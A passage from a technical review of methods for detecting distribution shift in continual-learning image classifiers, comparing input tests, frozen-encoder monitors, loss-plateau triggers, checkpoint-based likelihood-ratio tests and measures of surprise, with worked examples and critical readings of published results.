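| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier trained to separate the windows | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The tests on class probabilities did best overall, but results varied greatly between shifts. With 100 images, they detected strong noise 63% of the time and the removal of examples from one class 7% of the time. They detected the weakest noise in only 10% of trials, even with 10,000 images. One unexpected alarm revealed a difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. This difference did not harm the classifier.

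Later comparisons changed the ranking. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) used the same benchmark and let automated software choose and train the model that separates the windows. Training on raw images gave higher power with large samples, while using a pretrained classifier's outputs worked better with small ones. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, found a trained classifier best overall on 130,486 retinal images. After training on 1,000 images, it detected a change in image quality 81% of the time from another 100 images and every time from 500. MMD with a learned kernel detected this change 42% of the time from 500. Only the classifier detected a change in the patients' sex, and it needed 30,000 training images to do so 79% of the time. The classifier also had to be a large network, since a shallow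 one detected the change in quality only 18% of the time from 500 images.

These findings are consistent if the best method depends on how much new data is available. Rabanser and colleagues had to split each small sample between training and testing the classifier, whereas Koch and colleagues supplied separate training images from the new distribution. A continual learner that waits for thousands of new images will already have trained on them, so pretrained features or outputs are usually better for detecting a shift early.

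A test on a network's features can detect a change that a test on its outputs misses, and vice versa. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed this first with two chest X-ray classifiers. The researchers moved the features in directions that don't affect the final layer's outputs, so all 18 outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. An MMD test on the features detected the change in all six trials, while an MMD test on the outputs detected it in none. When the researchers altered the images, for example by blurring or darkening them, the feature test detected 97% of the changes and the output test 52%. Yet the size of the change in the features was no better than a simple average at predicting how much less accurate the predicted probabilities would become. In two other networks, the feature test detected none of the small constant changes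 made to the outputs, while the output test detected four out of six.

A change that leaves every output the same is harmless to a frozen classifier but may harm a continual learner, because the features also determine the next update. For example, a two-weight model with weights (0, 1) outputs 1 for both (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the target is 0, training on the first input changes the weights to (0, 0), and training on the second changes them to (−0.5, 0.5). An output test would not distinguish these inputs, even though they affect what the model learned earlier in different ways. This is a reason to monitor features in continual learning, even if this causes some alarms about harmless changes.

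### Choosing the reference window

A sliding reference contains the inputs just before the current window and moves forward with it. It can miss slow drift because both windows drift together. For example, if average brightness falls by 0.0002 standard deviations per image and each window has 120 images, the averages of neighbouring windows differ by only 0.024 standard deviations. The chance of an alarm is then about 1.1%, almost the same as with no drift, even though brightness falls by a full standard deviation over 5,000 images. With a fixed reference of the same size, the chance of an alarm would have reached 90% after about 2,500 images.

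A sliding reference also leaves little time to detect an abrupt change. The difference between the two windows is greatest when the change point lies exactly between them, and it disappears once the reference contains only data from after the change. A test that runs too rarely can therefore miss the change.

A fixed reference keeps the contrast, but it becomes outdated. If the crossing software always compared new images with its first summer morning, it would raise an alarm every night and probably throughout the winter, even though the learner may have handled these conditions well for months. Replacing the reference after each confirmed change avoids the repeated alarms, but a false alarm then discards a good reference, and a late alarm may fill the new reference with a mixture of old and new data.

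A very large reference sample adds almost no sampling noise, which cuts the number of new images needed for the brightness test from 120 to 60. However, *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that most methods repeat a calculation over the whole reference sample for every decision. On a fast stream, this can take more computation than the learner's predictions.

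### LargeMonitor

LargeMonitor, a system that Yuan and colleagues presented in June 2026, combines a sliding reference with a frozen network. The network is a DINOv3 image encoder, trained on images without human annotations. Because its weights never change, it always produces the same features for a given image, whereas signals taken from the learner can change as it trains.

LargeMonitor keeps the features of the M most recent images in a buffer. When a batch of B images arrives, it compares their features F_t, a table with one row per image, with the buffer's table F_M. The printed measure is a form of centred kernel alignment,

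C_t = ‖F_tᵀ F_M‖² / (‖F_tᵀ F_t‖ ‖F_Mᵀ F_M‖),

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and both tables have first been centred. The numerator is undefined unless B equals M, because F_tᵀ has B columns and F_M has M rows. LargeMonitor's buffer is much larger than a batch. Even with equal sizes, the formula would pair the first image in the batch with the first in the buffer, and so on, although the paired images have no connection. Researchers normally use this measure to compare two networks' features for the same images, where the pairing makes sense.

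Replacing the numerator with ‖F_t F_Mᵀ‖² would solve both problems. C_t would then be the cosine similarity between the covariance matrices of the batch and the buffer, which fits Yuan and colleagues' description of a covariance-based measure. If the buffer's features varied only in one direction and the batch's varied equally in that direction and another, C_t would be 0.71. If the batch's features varied only in the other direction, C_t would be 0. However, centring normally subtracts the average feature vector, so a change that moves every image's features by the same amount would not affect C_t. An MMD test on the same features could detect such a shift.

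A single low similarity may be chance, so LargeMonitor adds up the evidence with a cumulative-sum rule:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (μ_t − C_t) − κ_d σ_t).

Here μ_t is the median of recent similarities and σ_t is their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. The constant κ_d sets how large a drop the rule ignores. The system raises an alarm when the sum S_t exceeds κ_h σ_t, then resets S_t and the baseline.

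Yuan and colleagues tested the detector on streams that introduce new classes and on CORe50, where the classes stay the same but the conditions change. They scored it by cumulative regret, which rises when detections are late or missing. A buffer of 64 images did much worse than larger ones because a small sample makes the similarity noisy. They report in the discussion that 1,024 was the best size and that 512 was also accurate except on CORe50, but in a caption they give 512 as the best size. Very large buffers can also hurt detection by smoothing out a transition.

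The smallest encoder, with 21 million parameters, was enough for streams with clearly different classes. On CORe50, only the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, reached zero regret, and the best of the three smaller ones scored 3. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to gradual changes that preserve the objects and alter only fine visual detail. Nightfall at the crossing is more like CORe50 than like a sudden switch to new classes, so an encoder small enough to run beside the camera might well detect it late.

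They say the detector needs no threshold tuning for each dataset, but its results depended on a multiplier k, apparently the alarm constant κ_h. With the largest encoder and k = 2, regret was 0 on one stream of new classes and 159 on CORe50. With k = 6, it was between 0 and 5 on all four streams tested, which better supports using a single setting across datasets.

#### Naming the cause

After an alarm, LargeMonitor sends the images furthest from the buffer to a large multimodal model, mainly Qwen3.6-Flash, to determine whether they show a new class, a new domain, corrupted data or only noise. The learner then increases training sharply for a new class and moderately for a new domain. For corrupted images, it trains more cautiously and keeps half of them out of its memory.

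To test this, Yuan and colleagues built a stream of ten tasks that alternates between new classes, changes of artistic style and corrupted images. They compared MVP-R, a continual-learning method that adapts a pretrained network with small trainable prompts and a replay buffer, to a version that used the diagnoses. With the diagnoses, average accuracy rose from 80.51% to 82.14% and final accuracy from 82.06% to 82.24%, though the second gain is smaller than the spread between runs. There is little evidence that the diagnoses are correct. Yuan and colleagues show one correct example but give no overall rate of correct diagnoses, and in their discussion they call the adapted learner an "oracle", which suggests that it may have received the true causes. They also report no results for a learner that responds to every alarm in the same way, so the benefit of knowing the cause remains unclear.

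#### Effect on accuracy

A separate experiment used only the alarms. After each one, the learner temporarily changed the number of training updates per batch and then returned to its usual number. The streams had overlapping classes and blurred task boundaries. MVP stored no examples, and MVP-R stored 500 or 2,000:

| Stored examples | Dataset | Average accuracy, without → with LargeMonitor | Final accuracy, without → with LargeMonitor |
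|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | CIFAR-100 | 68.18 → 69.86 | 64.70 → 63.06 |
| 0 | Tiny-ImageNet | 71.25 → 70.65 | 59.35 → 61.36 |
| 0 | ImageNet-R | 38.43 → 41.66 | 31.71 → 33.99 |
| 500 | CIFAR-100 | 76.41 → 77.90 | 80.73 → 79.71 |
| 500 | Tiny-ImageNet | 77.60 → 78.21 | 69.57 → 69.64 |
| 500 | ImageNet-R | 46.49 → 49.16 | 43.63 → 44.03 |
| 2,000 | CIFAR-100 | 78.16 → 80.00 | 84.10 → 84.17 |
| 2,000 | Tiny-ImageNet | 80.85 → 81.47 | 76.45 → 76.53 |
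| 2,000 | ImageNet-R | 48.11 → 51.86 | 47.29 → 49.28 |

Three of the 18 figures fell, although Yuan and colleagues call the improvements consistent. Their text reports a rise from 38.43 to 41.66 on Tiny-ImageNet, but their table lists those figures under ImageNet-R. Without stored examples, average accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet went down. Average accuracy measures performance throughout the stream, so a learner that adapts quickly after each change scores higher. Final accuracy depends more on what the learner still remembers at the end. Four of the seven gains in final accuracy were under half a point, smaller than the spread between runs.

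On CIFAR-100, average accuracy rose while final accuracy fell, whether the learner stored no examples or 500. Extra training after an alarm may have helped with new data and damaged older knowledge, although the falls are small enough to be partly chance. The comparison also lacks a learner that makes the same extra updates at random times, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from detecting the changes and how much from additional training.

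### Changes that leave the inputs alone

The blind spot in the factory example, where the defect rate changed but the inputs did not, affects every test on inputs alone. To prove this, suppose that two cities have identical crossings, cameras and traffic, and that only one of them starts counting electric bicycles as motor vehicles on 1 June. The images at both crossings follow the same distribution before and after that date. A detector that sees only images must calculate its alarm from them, perhaps with some random numbers of its own. The same distribution of images therefore gives the same distribution of alarms:

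P(alarm by step t, if the rule changes) = P(alarm by step t, if it does not).

The right-hand side is the probability of a false alarm. If the detector keeps this at 1%, it has a 1% chance of raising an alarm after the rule changes, which is no better than guessing. The proof allows any calculation, so it applies to MMD, a trained classifier and a frozen encoder with billions of parameters. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a similar result for models that predict their own errors from the inputs. If only the correct answers change, no combination of the predicted errors detects the change better than chance.

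Pullu and colleagues found the same limit on 20 artificial streams, from five families, in which the relation between inputs and classes changed but the inputs did not. Four kinds of test on individual features missed every change in four of the families and detected the changes in the fifth only because of an error in the program that generated it. Tests that compared inputs and class labels together, such as MMD, detected the changes in all five.

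A test that checks each column separately can miss a change even when class labels are included. Suppose that objects on the left of an image belong to class A and those on the right to class B, in equal numbers, and that the two classes then swap sides. The positions and the classes each have the same distribution as before, and only their combination has changed. In experiments by Pullu and colleagues, a test that checked every column separately, including the class column, missed all the changes in two of the five families.

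The proof does not cover the outputs of a learner that is training on class labels. Once the crossing software starts learning the city's new rule, it will classify the same images of electric bicycles differently. A monitor that tracks those outputs could then detect the change, but the information would have come from the labels.

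## Watching the learner's loss and saved weights

When class labels arrive with the data, a monitoring program can compare the learner's predictions with the correct answers. It can then detect changes that no test on the images alone can detect, such as the city's new rule for electric bicycles, and it still needs no task labels. The training loss is the signal of this kind that requires the least extra computation, since the learner already computes it at every step.

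### Why the loss jumps and why the jump fades

For a classifier, the loss on an example is usually −log p(y | x, θ), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training lowers the loss on the kind of data the learner has been receiving. When a different kind arrives, the loss usually rises because the weights fit it less well.

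This rise can be very short. Suppose the two-weight model receives its first example, input (1, 1) with target 2, three times, and then its second example, input (1, 0) with target 0, three times. The squared errors before each update are 4, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The change appears as a single 1 because the model adapts after one update. An alarm with a threshold of 2 would go off at the start of the stream and miss the change. A threshold of 0.5 would catch it, but in a noisy stream one high loss could also come from a blurred image or a wrong label.

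The 4 at the start is a separate problem. A learner's loss falls as it improves, so a value that is normal early on can be a sign of change later. With three classes, the crossing software starts with a loss of about 1.1, the same as if it gave each class equal probability. If its usual loss a month later is 0.2 and nightfall raises it to 0.5, the loss is high for that month but still lower than on the first morning. If night falls while the software is still learning quickly, the loss may keep falling, but more slowly for a while.

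As a learner adapts to a shift, its loss shows less evidence of that shift. Titsias and colleagues used a simple learner with one parameter θ that tracks the average of a stream of numbers y. Its loss is ½(y − θ)², and its update is θ_new = θ_old + 0.1 (y − θ_old). If the average jumps by d, the resulting error is d at first, 0.9d after one update and 0.81d after two, so the extra loss shrinks by 19% per step. Over all steps, the extra loss adds up to 1/0.19, or about 5.3, times its initial value. A program watching the loss therefore gets only about five steps' worth of evidence, however long it waits. If the learner moves half the distance at each update instead of a tenth, the program gets 1.3 steps' worth.

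### Plateaus and peaks

Aljundi and colleagues' rule avoids much of this difficulty because it does not need to detect the jump quickly. Their learner protects its weights while the loss is low and steady, before any change. It uses a later jump only as a sign that it will soon have something new to protect.

The program keeps a short window of recent losses (five in the face-recognition experiments) and calculates their mean and variance. The learner takes several gradient steps on each batch, but the window records only the losses from the first. Two events matter:

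- A plateau occurs when the mean and the variance are both below fixed thresholds. The learner then estimates how important each weight is, using a buffer of high-loss examples, and saves its current weights as the anchor for a penalty. The program stores the window's mean μ_old and standard deviation σ_old, empties the window and stops looking for plateaus.
- A peak occurs when the mean of the window rises above μ_old + σ_old. The program then starts looking for plateaus again.

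Suppose the thresholds are 0.4 for the mean and 0.01 for the variance, and the crossing software's losses are 1.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The last five have a mean of 0.38 and a variance of 0.0056, both below the thresholds, so the program records a plateau and sets the level for a peak at about 0.455. The next five daytime batches have losses of 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the first dark batch then has a loss of 1.0, the mean of the last five losses rises to 0.48, and the program records a peak. If the dark batches instead have losses of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 as the learner adapts, the mean never exceeds 0.44, and the program records no peak.

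The penalty protects the daytime weights in both cases. But without a peak, the program never looks for another plateau, so the learner doesn't protect anything it learns after the first one, whether during the rest of the day or at night.

Aljundi and colleagues describe the level for a peak as the 85% point of a normal distribution fitted to the previous plateau. That is correct for a single loss, but the mean of five independent losses varies less and would exceed the level by chance only about 1.3% of the time. In practice, false peaks are probably more common because σ_old comes from just five losses, which the program selected for their low variance. A false peak does limited harm because it leads to another estimate of the weights' importance at the next plateau, which the learner averages with the earlier ones. Adding the estimates, as the original version of the penalty did, would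 have produced very large values and made training unstable.

In the main experiment, a network was trained on six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory* to tell the actors apart. An annotator told it only whether two consecutive sequences of faces showed the same person. Without the penalty, accuracy rose by 20%, then began to decline after the third episode. With the penalty, accuracy kept rising and ended equal to that of a network that saw the same data once in shuffled order. On *Breaking Bad*, where the lighting varies more, the network with the penalty reached up to twice the accuracy of the one without it.

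These results show that the whole system reduces forgetting, but they don't measure how well it detects changes. The ablation study, which removes or replaces parts of the system, varied the buffer and the averaging of the importance estimates. It didn't compare updates at plateaus with updates at fixed intervals, so the benefit of updating at plateaus is unknown.

### Online-LoRA

*Online-LoRA* (Wei, Li and Marculescu, 2024) applied the plateau rule to pretrained Vision Transformers, a common type of image network. At each plateau, the learner freezes its current LoRA adapter, merges it into the network's weights and starts a new one. Merging keeps the network from growing with each plateau. The learner also penalises changes to important adapter weights and stores the four highest-loss examples for further training.

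The method assumes that the model converges before each change. If a task ends before the loss has settled, there is no plateau, and the same adapter goes on to learn the next task.

Wei and colleagues count a peak only when the window's mean rises, within a single batch, by more than the window's standard deviation. In the crossing example, the first dark loss of 0.6 raises the mean from 0.34 to 0.40. That rise of 0.06 exceeds the previous standard deviation of 0.05, so this rule would record the peak that the rule of Aljundi and colleagues missed. But it can miss a gradual change. If the loss climbs by s with every batch, the mean of the last five losses also rises by s per batch, while their standard deviation is about 1.4s, so the climb never counts as a peak, however high the loss gets. The rule of Aljundi and colleagues would eventually detect the climb, because it compares the window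 with a stored plateau.

The thresholds for a plateau also depend heavily on the dataset. Wei and colleagues chose them by grid search, separately for each of five image collections:

| Dataset | Threshold for the mean | Threshold for the variance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.6 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.2 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5.6 | 0.06 |
| CORe50 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| CUB-200 | 24.0 | 1.0 |

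A learner on CUB-200 might never record a plateau with the CIFAR-100 settings, and a learner on CIFAR-100 could record one long before it had learned much if it used the CUB-200 settings. Yuan and colleagues criticize loss-based triggers because someone who deploys a learner on a new stream cannot run a grid search on data that have not arrived yet.

The direct evidence that Online-LoRA detects changes is one loss curve from a stream of ten CIFAR-100 tasks. Wei and colleagues match the stream's nine task changes to nine peaks in the loss, but they mark only two of the peaks on the curve and note that it contains others. They do not report detection delays or count false alarms. The test is also easy, because every change brings ten classes that the learner has never trained on.

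The accuracy results are better documented. With the larger of two networks, Online-LoRA had the highest final accuracy on all five datasets, even though the competing replay methods stored 500 examples. On CORe50 it scored 93.7%, compared with 88.0% for the next best method and 95.6% for ordinary training on shuffled data. On CIFAR-100 it scored 49.4%, less than one point ahead of the next best method, while shuffled training reached 89.5%. With the smaller network, one replay method was slightly ahead of Online-LoRA on CIFAR-100 and another was 1.5 points ahead on ImageNet-R, according to the paper's table, although Wei and colleagues say that Online-LoRA beat every rival there too.

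Removing both the new adapters and the penalty lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 48.2% to 36.1%. As with Aljundi and colleagues, there is no comparison with a learner that starts new adapters at fixed intervals. The 12-point drop therefore shows that adapters and penalties help, but not that the loss is a good signal for when to introduce them.

### Scoring new data with a saved copy

Neither plateau rule has a known false-alarm rate. A statistical test can provide one, and *Online Detection of Changes in Moment--Based Projections* (Steland, 2026) uses such a test to decide when a network needs retraining. But standard tests assume that successive observations are independent and follow the same distribution until a change occurs. A learner's losses don't meet this condition, because each update changes the model that produces the next loss.

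Titsias and colleagues solve this by scoring new data with a checkpoint. They save a frozen copy of the weights, θ_{t−T}, and train the learner for another T steps. Then they compute the checkpoint's loss on each of the T batches that arrived during those steps.

In the two-weight example, the learner's errors on three copies of the first example were 4, 0 and 0. A checkpoint with both weights at zero has an error of 4 on all three. The data did not change, and only the checkpoint's errors stayed constant.

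Within a task, the batches are independent draws from one distribution. The checkpoint depends only on data up to step t − T, so it is a fixed function with respect to the later batches, and the scores it gives them are also independent and identically distributed. This argument fails for the learner's own losses because its weights at step t depend on the batch at step t − 1, so an unusual batch affects both its own loss and the next one.

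The argument does not make a dependent stream independent: a checkpoint still gives similar scores to successive images of the same waiting car.

A fixed checkpoint also keeps providing evidence after a change. In the tracked-average example, the learner provided about five steps' worth of evidence in total. A checkpoint saved before the jump has the same extra loss at every step, so it provides 50 steps' worth over 50 steps.

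However, the checkpoint must give different scores to the old and new data. If the tracked average moves from 1 to −1 and the checkpoint is at 0, the squared errors have the same distribution before and after, so the method can't detect the change. Titsias and colleagues point out that a network with random weights has a similar weakness, because its predictions are about equally poor on every task. The checkpoint doesn't have to be well trained, though. On a simulated series with seven changes, the method made no errors when the learner's step length was 0.1, 0.001 (far too small) or 0.5 (too large).

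### The generalised likelihood ratio test

The program now has T scores and must check whether their distribution changed partway through. It compares two explanations. The first is that all the scores come from a single normal distribution. The second is that the scores before some step τ come from one normal distribution and the rest come from another, with a different mean, variance or both. A likelihood ratio test measures how much more probable the scores are under the second explanation. The generalised likelihood ratio test estimates the means and variances from the scores, because they aren't known in advance.

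When a normal distribution is fitted to n scores with variance S, their log-likelihood is −(n/2)(log 2πS + 1). If n₁ scores come before the split and n₂ after it, twice the gain from splitting is

T log S − n₁ log S₁ − n₂ log S₂,

where S₁ and S₂ are the variances of the two parts. The other terms cancel because n₁ + n₂ = T. The program calculates this for every permitted split, and the largest value is the test statistic Z. If Z exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm and gives the best split as the date of the change.

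Suppose T is 100, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and their mean jumps by d halfway through. The variance of the whole window is then 1 + d²/4, while each half has a variance of 1, so Z is about 100 log(1 + d²/4). Z is about 22 for a jump of one standard deviation and 69 for a jump of two. The test also responds to changes in spread. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation doubles halfway through, Z is again about 22.

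Even when nothing has changed, some split always looks better than no split, and the program picks the best of many splits. Titsias and colleagues therefore found the thresholds by simulating 100 million windows with no change. For T = 100 and at least 25 scores on each side of the split, Z exceeds 14.3 in 1% of these windows, 24.7 in 0.01% and 34.7 in 0.0001%.

### Keeping the total error below a limit

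One task can last for many tests, and each is another chance of a false alarm. Titsias and colleagues set a limit δ on the total and give the tests shrinking shares of it. Counting from zero after the last alarm, test i may raise a false alarm with probability

δ_i = (1 − η) η^i δ,

where η is a decay factor between 0 and 1, not the learning rate. The probability of at least one false alarm is no greater than the sum of these probabilities. This holds even though neighbouring windows share half their data, because the rule for adding probabilities does not require independent tests. For tests 0 to n, the sum is

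δ (1 − η^{n+1}),

which stays below δ however long the task lasts.

They used δ = 0.0001 and η = 0.99, which gives the first test an allowed error of one in a million and a threshold of 34.7. The first 69 tests, covering about 3,450 steps, use half of the total allowed error. Dividing the error among tests makes the first one less sensitive. It can detect a jump of about 1.3 standard deviations in the middle of the window, compared with about 1.1 if it could use the whole 0.0001.

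The limit applies to each task separately, so the probability of at least one false alarm over 40 tasks could reach 0.4%, which is still very low if the assumptions hold.

### Delay

The test needs enough scores on both sides of a split to estimate two variances, so it excludes splits within a margin of each end of the window. With T = 100 and a margin of 25, a test at step t covers changes between about 75 and 25 steps earlier. The program runs a test every 100 − 2 × 25 = 50 steps, so each step is a candidate split in exactly one test.

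A test at step 1,000 covers changes from step 926 to step 975. A change at step 975 triggers the alarm 25 steps later, but a change at step 976 isn't detected until the test at step 1,050, 74 steps later. The delay ranges from about 25 to 75 steps and averages around 50.

A change in the last 25 steps of a window can also push Z over the threshold, and the program would then date it too early. To prevent this, the program checks the first split inside the margin as well. If that split fits better than any permitted one, the program waits for the next test.

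These delays apply only if the first test that could detect a change does so. If that test misses it, the next window contains fewer than 25 scores from before the change, or none, and soon every checkpoint comes from after it. The method does not carry weak evidence from one test to the next, so it has essentially one chance to detect each change.

Memory use is modest, at about two checkpoints with these settings. The published algorithm also keeps the last 100 batches to score them when a test is due. A program could avoid this by scoring each batch with both checkpoints on arrival and keeping only the scores. If class labels arrive late, the scores do too, which adds to the detection delay.

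### The experiments

Titsias and colleagues released the work in 2020 and published it in *Statistics and Computing* in 2022. They tested the method on five streams built from MNIST digits and CIFAR-100 photographs. For the digits they used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and for the photographs an 18-layer residual network, both small by current standards.

Three of the five streams were standard benchmarks. Split MNIST had five tasks, Permuted MNIST had ten tasks that each scrambled the pixels differently, and Split CIFAR-100 had 20 tasks of five classes each. In the other two streams, only one class changed from one task to the next. One moved through the digits in nine tasks (0 and 1, then 2 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). The hardest stream used 44 CIFAR-100 classes in 40 tasks of five classes, and each task after the first replaced one class from the task before.

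Every task lasted at least 500 steps, then ended with a probability of 0.5% at each step. Tasks therefore averaged about 700 steps, and the window of 100 never contained two changes. The streams must have repeated images, because an average task required 7,000 (700 batches of 10) and five CIFAR-100 classes contain only 3,000.

The Bayesian baseline monitored the learner's current loss and estimated the probability of a change at each step. A simpler baseline used a t-test to compare the losses on each batch with those on the previous one. The score was the Jaccard index, which is 1 when the reported and true change points match perfectly and 0 when none match. A reported change point counted as correct if it was within 5 steps of a true one. The table gives averages over 10 repeats, with the checkpoint method first and the best of four settings of the Bayesian baseline second:

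| Stream | Batches of 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 1.00 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Permuted MNIST | 0.77 / 0.66 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| MNIST, one class at a time | 0.72 / 0.45 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.86 |
| CIFAR, one class at a time | 0.24 / 0.07 | 0.80 / 0.43 | 0.98 / 0.81 | 0.98 / 0.96 |

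The checkpoint method had a large advantage on the streams that changed one class at a time, but on the others the advantage mostly disappeared once batches reached 20 or 50. The t-test did much worse with small batches. On the hardest stream, it scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.12 for batches of 10, 20 and 50.

Batch size matters so much because the score is an average over the batch, and its random variation shrinks with the square root of the batch size. On the hardest stream, only about a fifth of the images in a batch belong to the new class, so the average moves by only about a fifth of the difference between new and old images' scores. The new images must score about 2.1 standard deviations worse than the old ones to move the batch score by 1.3 of its own standard deviations in batches of 10, but only 0.9 worse in batches of 50. About 96% of the reported change points were correct, so the low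 score of 0.24 means that the method missed roughly three quarters of the true ones.

The comparison favours the checkpoint method because the 5-step tolerance applies to the estimated date of the change, not to the time of the alarm. The checkpoint method can use 25 or more later batches to estimate that date, while the t-test must give a result as soon as the next batch arrives. The Bayesian baseline also appears to have dated changes at the time of its alarms. The results therefore show that the checkpoint method dates changes accurately in hindsight, but not that it raises alarms sooner. Some of its advantage may come from waiting rather than from the checkpoints.

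Titsias and colleagues chose δ and T in preliminary runs on Split MNIST and kept the same settings for the other four streams. The perfect scores on Split MNIST are therefore less informative than the scores on the other streams.

### Where the assumptions fail

The error limit depends on the scores being normally distributed. An average over many examples is close to normal, but an average over ten may not be, especially if a few examples have very high losses. For classifiers, Titsias and colleagues take the logarithm of each example's loss before averaging, which reduces the influence of these extremes.

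On Permuted MNIST with batches of 10, the method found nearly all the true change points, but only 79% of those it reported were correct. That is about two false alarms in a stream of ten tasks, although the limit was set at a probability of 0.01% per task. With batches of 20, all the reported change points were correct. The guarantee depends on how accurate the normal approximation is, so a user with small batches should check the false-alarm rate on data without changes.

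The method also assumes that each change is abrupt. If the mean score rises by three standard deviations all at once in the middle of a window, Z is about 118. If the same rise is spread evenly over 500 steps, each window contains only a fifth of it, which adds about 2 to Z, far below the threshold of 34.7. Later tests do no better, because the program keeps replacing its checkpoints. The method could easily miss dusk at the crossing, and a sliding reference window has the same weakness.

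The method does not need class labels, however. The test works with any score that the checkpoint can calculate, and Titsias and colleagues allow for observations that consist only of inputs. If the score were the error in reconstructing the input, the program would need neither kind of label. But like every test on inputs alone, it would miss a change in how labels depend on inputs if the distribution of inputs stayed the same.

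Finally, Titsias and colleagues assume that earlier tasks never return. After each alarm, their learner adds a new set of outputs and a new replay buffer for the detected task. It can also undo the latest updates by returning to a checkpoint from before the change. It has no step for recognising an old task, so if the crossing software detected every change between day and night, it would add a new set of outputs each dusk and dawn, and what it had learned on earlier nights would stay with the old outputs.

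## Measuring how surprising an observation is

A classifier's loss is one measure of surprise, but a monitoring program may instead need to measure how much an observation changes the learner's beliefs, or how likely it is that the data have changed. The same observation can score high on one of these measures and low on another. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions from research on the brain and sorts them by what they measure. The three that matter most for detecting distribution shift are Shannon surprise, Bayesian surprise and Bayes factor surprise.

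### Three definitions

Suppose that an unknown parameter θ determines the distribution of the data, and that the learner's belief about θ is a probability distribution b(θ). Let y be whatever the learner predicts, which may be a class label, an input or a measurement of an input. Only the first of these requires class labels. The learner's predictive distribution averages over the possible values of θ:

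P(y; b) = ∫ p(y | θ) b(θ) dθ.

Shannon surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what it then observed:

S_Shannon = −log P(y; b).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and a one-in-a-million event has 13.8.

Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation moves the belief. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, used it to predict where people look when they watch video. Bayes' rule turns the belief b into b′(θ) = p(y | θ) b(θ) / P(y; b), and the surprise is the KL divergence between the two:

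S_Bayes = ∫ b′(θ) log (b′(θ) / b(θ)) dθ.

It is zero if the observation leaves the belief unchanged. Some papers, such as *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016), swap b and b′, which generally gives a different number.

Bayes factor surprise comes from Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*. It compares the current belief with a fresh prior b₀, the belief of a learner that knows a change has just happened but has seen no data since:

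S_BF = P(y; b₀) / P(y; b).

An S_BF above 1 means that the observation was more probable under the fresh prior than under the current belief. The logarithm of S_BF is the Shannon surprise under the current belief minus the Shannon surprise under the fresh prior.

An ordinary neural network stores one value for each weight, so it has no distribution b to update. Measuring Bayesian surprise about the weights requires a learner that stores an uncertainty for each weight, like that of Zeno and colleagues. Postdictive surprise is a substitute that takes less computation. It is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the same input before and after an update. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used this substitute in its experiments.

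### One observation under two beliefs

Suppose that the program at the crossing measures how dark each image is, on a scale where the daytime average is 0 and the random variation between images has variance 1. It estimates the current mean darkness, θ. Its current distribution for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance v, written N(0, v). The next image has a darkness of y = 3.

The predictive distribution is N(0, 1 + v), because uncertainty about the mean adds to the variation between images. The first two measures of surprise are therefore

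S_Shannon = ½ log(2π(1 + v)) + y² / (2(1 + v)),

S_Bayes = ½ [log(1 + v) − v/(1 + v) + v y²/(1 + v)²].

An uncertain learner and a confident one get very different results:

| Belief before | Shannon surprise | Belief after | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 3.52 | N(1.5, 0.5) | 1.22 |
| N(0, 0.01) | 5.38 | N(0.03, 0.0099) | 0.044 |

The confident learner assigns the observation a lower probability, but its belief barely changes. It assumes that the mean never changes, and N(0, 0.01) is the belief it would have reached by starting from N(0, 1) and seeing 99 images with an average darkness of 0, so one more image counts for about a hundredth of the evidence. If night has fallen and every image now has a darkness of 3, the learner needs 100 of them to move its estimate halfway, to 1.5. Bayesian surprise is highest at the first dark image and falls from there. An alarm with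 a threshold of 0.1 nats would miss nightfall, even though an ordinary first observation under N(0, 1) produces 0.35 nats on average.

Wang and colleagues call such a learner "stubborn". The fixed threshold is part of the problem. If the confident learner's model is correct, its average Bayesian surprise is ½ log(1 + v), or 0.005 nats, so 0.044 is nearly nine times the normal level. A program that adjusted its threshold to the learner's confidence could notice the dark image. But in this example Bayesian surprise would still have no advantage over Shannon surprise, because both increase with y² and so rank observations in the same order at any given level of confidence. In real data, *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* found that the two measures usually had a correlation above 0.9 over the course of a recording.

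Another measure, confidence-corrected surprise, increases rather than decreases with the learner's confidence when an observation conflicts with its belief. It is the KL divergence from the learner's current belief to the belief that a learner with a flat prior would hold after seeing only the new observation. If that second belief is N(3, 1), the divergence is 4.5 nats when the current belief is N(0, 1) and 6.3 nats when it is the more confident N(0, 0.01).

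### Allowing for a change

The confident learner responds weakly because it assumes a stable world. Liakoni and colleagues instead assume that at each step, with probability h (the hazard rate), θ takes a new value drawn from the fresh prior. Otherwise it stays the same. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a change happened at this step:

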